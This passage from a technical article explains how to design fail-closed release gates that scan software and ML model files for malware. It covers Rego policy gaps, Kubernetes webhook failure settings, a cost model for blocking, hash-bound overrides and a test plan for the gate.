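Cloudsmith's guide also contains a policy much closer to step 8. It uses Hugging Face's scan results and blocks a model unless the scan is complete and its result is "safe".

The policy still has a possible hole. Cloudsmith wrote it in Rego, a language for such rules, as two reasons to block:

```
block if availability is not "COMPLETE"
block if scan_summary is not "SAFE"
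```

In Rego, a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false, and the rule that contains it doesn't apply. If a model's record had no scan information at all, neither reason would apply and the policy would let the model through. Cloudsmith may always fill in both fields, in which case this never happens. Turning the rule round removes the risk:

```
approved if availability is "COMPLETE" and scan_summary is "SAFE"
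block if not approved
```

| Scan record | Cloudsmith's version | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and safe | Pass | Pass |
| Complete and unsafe | Block | Block |
| Not complete | Block | Block |
| Missing | Pass | Block |

The reversed rule follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission. Both versions could block many harmless models. If Cloudsmith's summary follows the Hub's ratings, the policy would hold back 38.8% of the pickle-based files in Qin and colleagues' sample.

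### Kubernetes: Fail or Ignore

Kubernetes, the system for running software on many machines, makes administrators choose what happens when a check breaks down. Before it creates or changes anything, it can send the request to an admission webhook, a separate service that approves, refuses or alters it. A company could use one to run only software that its release gate has approved. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains the setting, called `failurePolicy`:

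| Webhook's answer | `Fail` | `Ignore` |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Accept the request | Accept the request |
| Refuse | Reject the request | Reject the request |
| Error, or no answer in time | Reject the request | Accept the request |

`Fail` is the default. The time limit is normally ten seconds, according to the Kubernetes reference documentation, which recommends a short one.

Kubernetes recommends setting webhooks that alter requests to `Ignore` and checking the result separately. Suppose one webhook adds a security setting to every program and another service refuses programs without it. If the webhook fails, programs that already have the setting still start, and the other service blocks the rest.

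A release gate can use the same division. For example, a tool that removes unexplained bytes from GGUF files can fail open if a fail-closed byte check runs after it, because that check will block any file the tool should have cleaned but didn't.

The `Fail` setting can make an outage much worse. iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay* describes an outage at Jetstack, a Kubernetes specialist. An automatic repair replaced the machines that ran Jetstack's webhook, and Kubernetes then rejected every change, including those needed to restore the webhook. To avoid this, the Kubernetes project advises administrators to run several copies of the webhook and to exclude the part of the system where it runs from the check.

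Even a short outage of the checks is inconvenient. Harness, which sells release software, reports in *Policy evaluation(OPA) failure in Prod2* (2026) that its policy checks failed intermittently for about 13 minutes in January, causing customers' releases that depended on them to fail too. A routine change to a large database caused the outage.

A release gate can limit this disruption by queuing releases while the scanner is down and retrying them automatically. A 13-minute outage then delays releases by roughly 13 minutes, and nobody has to restart them by hand. Repairs to the gate itself need a separate route with a person's approval, or a broken scanner could block its own replacement. Letting files through during an outage would be a mistake, because an attacker could wait for an outage or cause one with an archive that fills the scanner's disk.

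### When blocking is worth the cost

Whether to block an unscanned file depends on three quantities:

```
block if  p × H > C

p = probability that the file is malicious
H = harm if a malicious file gets out
C = cost of blocking the file
```

Suppose blocking an unscanned file costs $500, including the delay and the reviewer's time, and a malicious release would do $2 million of damage. Blocking is then worthwhile if more than one unscanned file in 4,000 is malicious. These figures are invented, and few organisations could estimate the harm precisely, but the harm is usually so much larger than the cost of a delay that even a very small chance that a file is malicious justifies blocking it.

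The probability also depends on what the gate does. Imagine a gate that meets 10,000 unscanned files a year, of which one is malicious. The expected harm is $200 per file, less than the $500 that blocking costs, so the team decides to let such files through. Attackers notice, and next year they send nine more:

| | Malicious files | Unscanned files | Expected harm per file | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
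| Before attackers notice | 1 | 10,000 | $200 | Pass |
| After attackers notice | 10 | 10,009 | about $2,000 | Block |

Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) gives the same reason for failing closed in software that checks AI agents' actions, where an attacker could cause errors by sending malformed data or using up the system's resources.

A team can't use its past experience with a fail-closed gate to judge whether it would be safe to let unreadable files through. Attackers have little reason to send such files to a gate that blocks them, so the team may see none for years.

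**Urgent security fixes** raise the cost of blocking. If attackers are already using a flaw and each day's delay costs $100,000, the threshold for a one-day block rises to one file in 20. An unscanned file from a known developer is probably less likely than that to be malicious, so releasing the fix is the better choice under this rule.

An attacker can call a malicious release urgent, so somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real and that the fix came from the developer, which takes much less than a day. The publisher can often get an urgent fix through the gate by leaving out the file that won't scan. In the six-file example, a fix to `client.whl` doesn't need a new copy of `samples.zip`. Running the gate on every build, not just on release day, also exposes unreadable files before a fix is urgent.

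**A file from an outside contributor** can also block a release if the gate cannot open it. For example, someone might add a damaged archive to an open-source project as test data. The project can prevent this by running the same checks on every contribution, so that the file blocks only the change that added it.

Some projects need damaged archives to test their software. They can keep those files out of the published package, since users rarely need them. Damaged test files still deserve a close look, because the xz-utils attacker hid harmful code in compressed test files.

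### Overrides for one file

An override should cover as little as possible. For the encrypted archive in the example, it could look like this:

```
file          samples.zip
SHA-256       9c41...07e2
release       2.4.0
verdict       incomplete: encrypted archive
requested by  Jonas Weber
approved by   Amina Osei
reason        opened by hand, contains 12 sound recordings
expires       12 December 2026
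```

The hash limits the override to one exact file. If anyone changes the archive, the hash no longer matches and the gate blocks it again. In GitLab's policies for software licences, by contrast, once someone approves a package with a certain licence, the approval also covers later versions of that package with the same licence. This is convenient for licences, but in a malware check it would let an attacker use an old approval for a new file.

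The hash function must also be strong. Releasebot's *Gitlab Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a November security notice about a weak hash in GitLab's approval system. Under certain conditions, a developer could change approved code without triggering a new approval.

The named person should not be the one who made the release. The same notice describes a flaw that sometimes let developers approve their own changes despite a policy forbidding it. GitLab also lets administrators give bypass rights to named users, who must state a reason, and it logs each use. Administrators can give the same rights to everyone with a role, such as all developers, which makes them much easier to misuse.

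**The expiry date** prevents the gate from reusing an old decision if the same file appears in a later release, when a newer scanner may be able to read it. It does not recall a release that is already public.

An override should apply only to files that the gate couldn't check. If the publisher disputes a "malicious" verdict, somebody needs to investigate the finding. The gate should store overrides where the release pipeline can't change them, and treat an unreadable override as no override.

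None of this helps if staff approve every request. That becomes more likely as the number of files grows, because one unscanned file blocks the whole release. If every release contained six pickle-based files, and each had an independent 7.2% chance of getting no valid scan result (the rate in Qin and colleagues' sample), a person would have to decide on about 36% of releases. People who see that many harmless files will probably stop looking closely.

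The best remedy is to remove the unnecessary blocks. GitLab's *Merge request approval security policies should account for security scan logic* points out that a gate should not report a failed scan when a project contains nothing for that scanner to examine. The gate described here avoids the problem by choosing scanners according to the files it finds, so a release without pickles doesn't need a pickle scan. But the gate has to confirm for itself that there is nothing to scan. Treating a lack of scanner output as proof would repeat GitLab's mistake.

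A team can also begin with a trial period. GitLab has a warning mode that lets developers proceed after giving a reason, and Kubernetes suggests trying new webhooks with `Ignore` in a small test area. The gate fails open during the trial, so the trial needs a fixed end date. Meanwhile, the team can count what the gate would have blocked and fix the most common causes, much as PyPI tested popular packages before it introduced its ZIP rules.

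Afterwards, the team should keep counting overrides. If the same kind of file needs an override every month, the publisher should change the file or find a scanner that can read it.

### Testing the gate itself

A gate that fails open looks normal until something goes wrong, so the team has to make things go wrong on purpose. Each test should send a complete release through the real gate to a private test repository:

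| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary release in which every file is clean | Publish |
| Wheel with the last 100 bytes cut off | Block |
| Scanner killed halfway through a file | Block |
| Scanner that exits with code 0 and an empty report | Block |
| One required scanner crashes and another succeeds | Block |
| Scan cancelled by a user | Block |
| Scan still running | Wait, then block at the time limit |
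| Harmless file larger than the scanner's size limit | Block |
| One byte changed after the scan | Block |
| Override for a different hash, or past its expiry date | Block |

The tests include an ordinary release because a gate that blocked everything would pass every other test. Cutting the end off the wheel removes its end record.

An empty report is the easiest test case to get wrong, because a gate that counts findings gets zero from both an empty report and a clean file. To distinguish them, the gate should accept a report only if it contains the file's hash, the scanner's version and a statement that the scan finished. GitLab's approval policies don't check whether scan reports are genuine or unaltered, so teams can filter out false alarms, but anyone who can edit the report can also change the result.

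A team should test its release gate with more than one scanner, making each fail in turn while the others work. GitLab's *Support `fallback_behavior` for MR approval policies*, the 2024 change that introduced the `fail: closed` setting, includes test instructions that begin with a policy requiring only one scanner. GitLab's gate still blocked correctly in that situation in 2026, and the fault appeared only when a second scanner succeeded. The team should repeat the tests whenever it updates a scanner or changes the gate.
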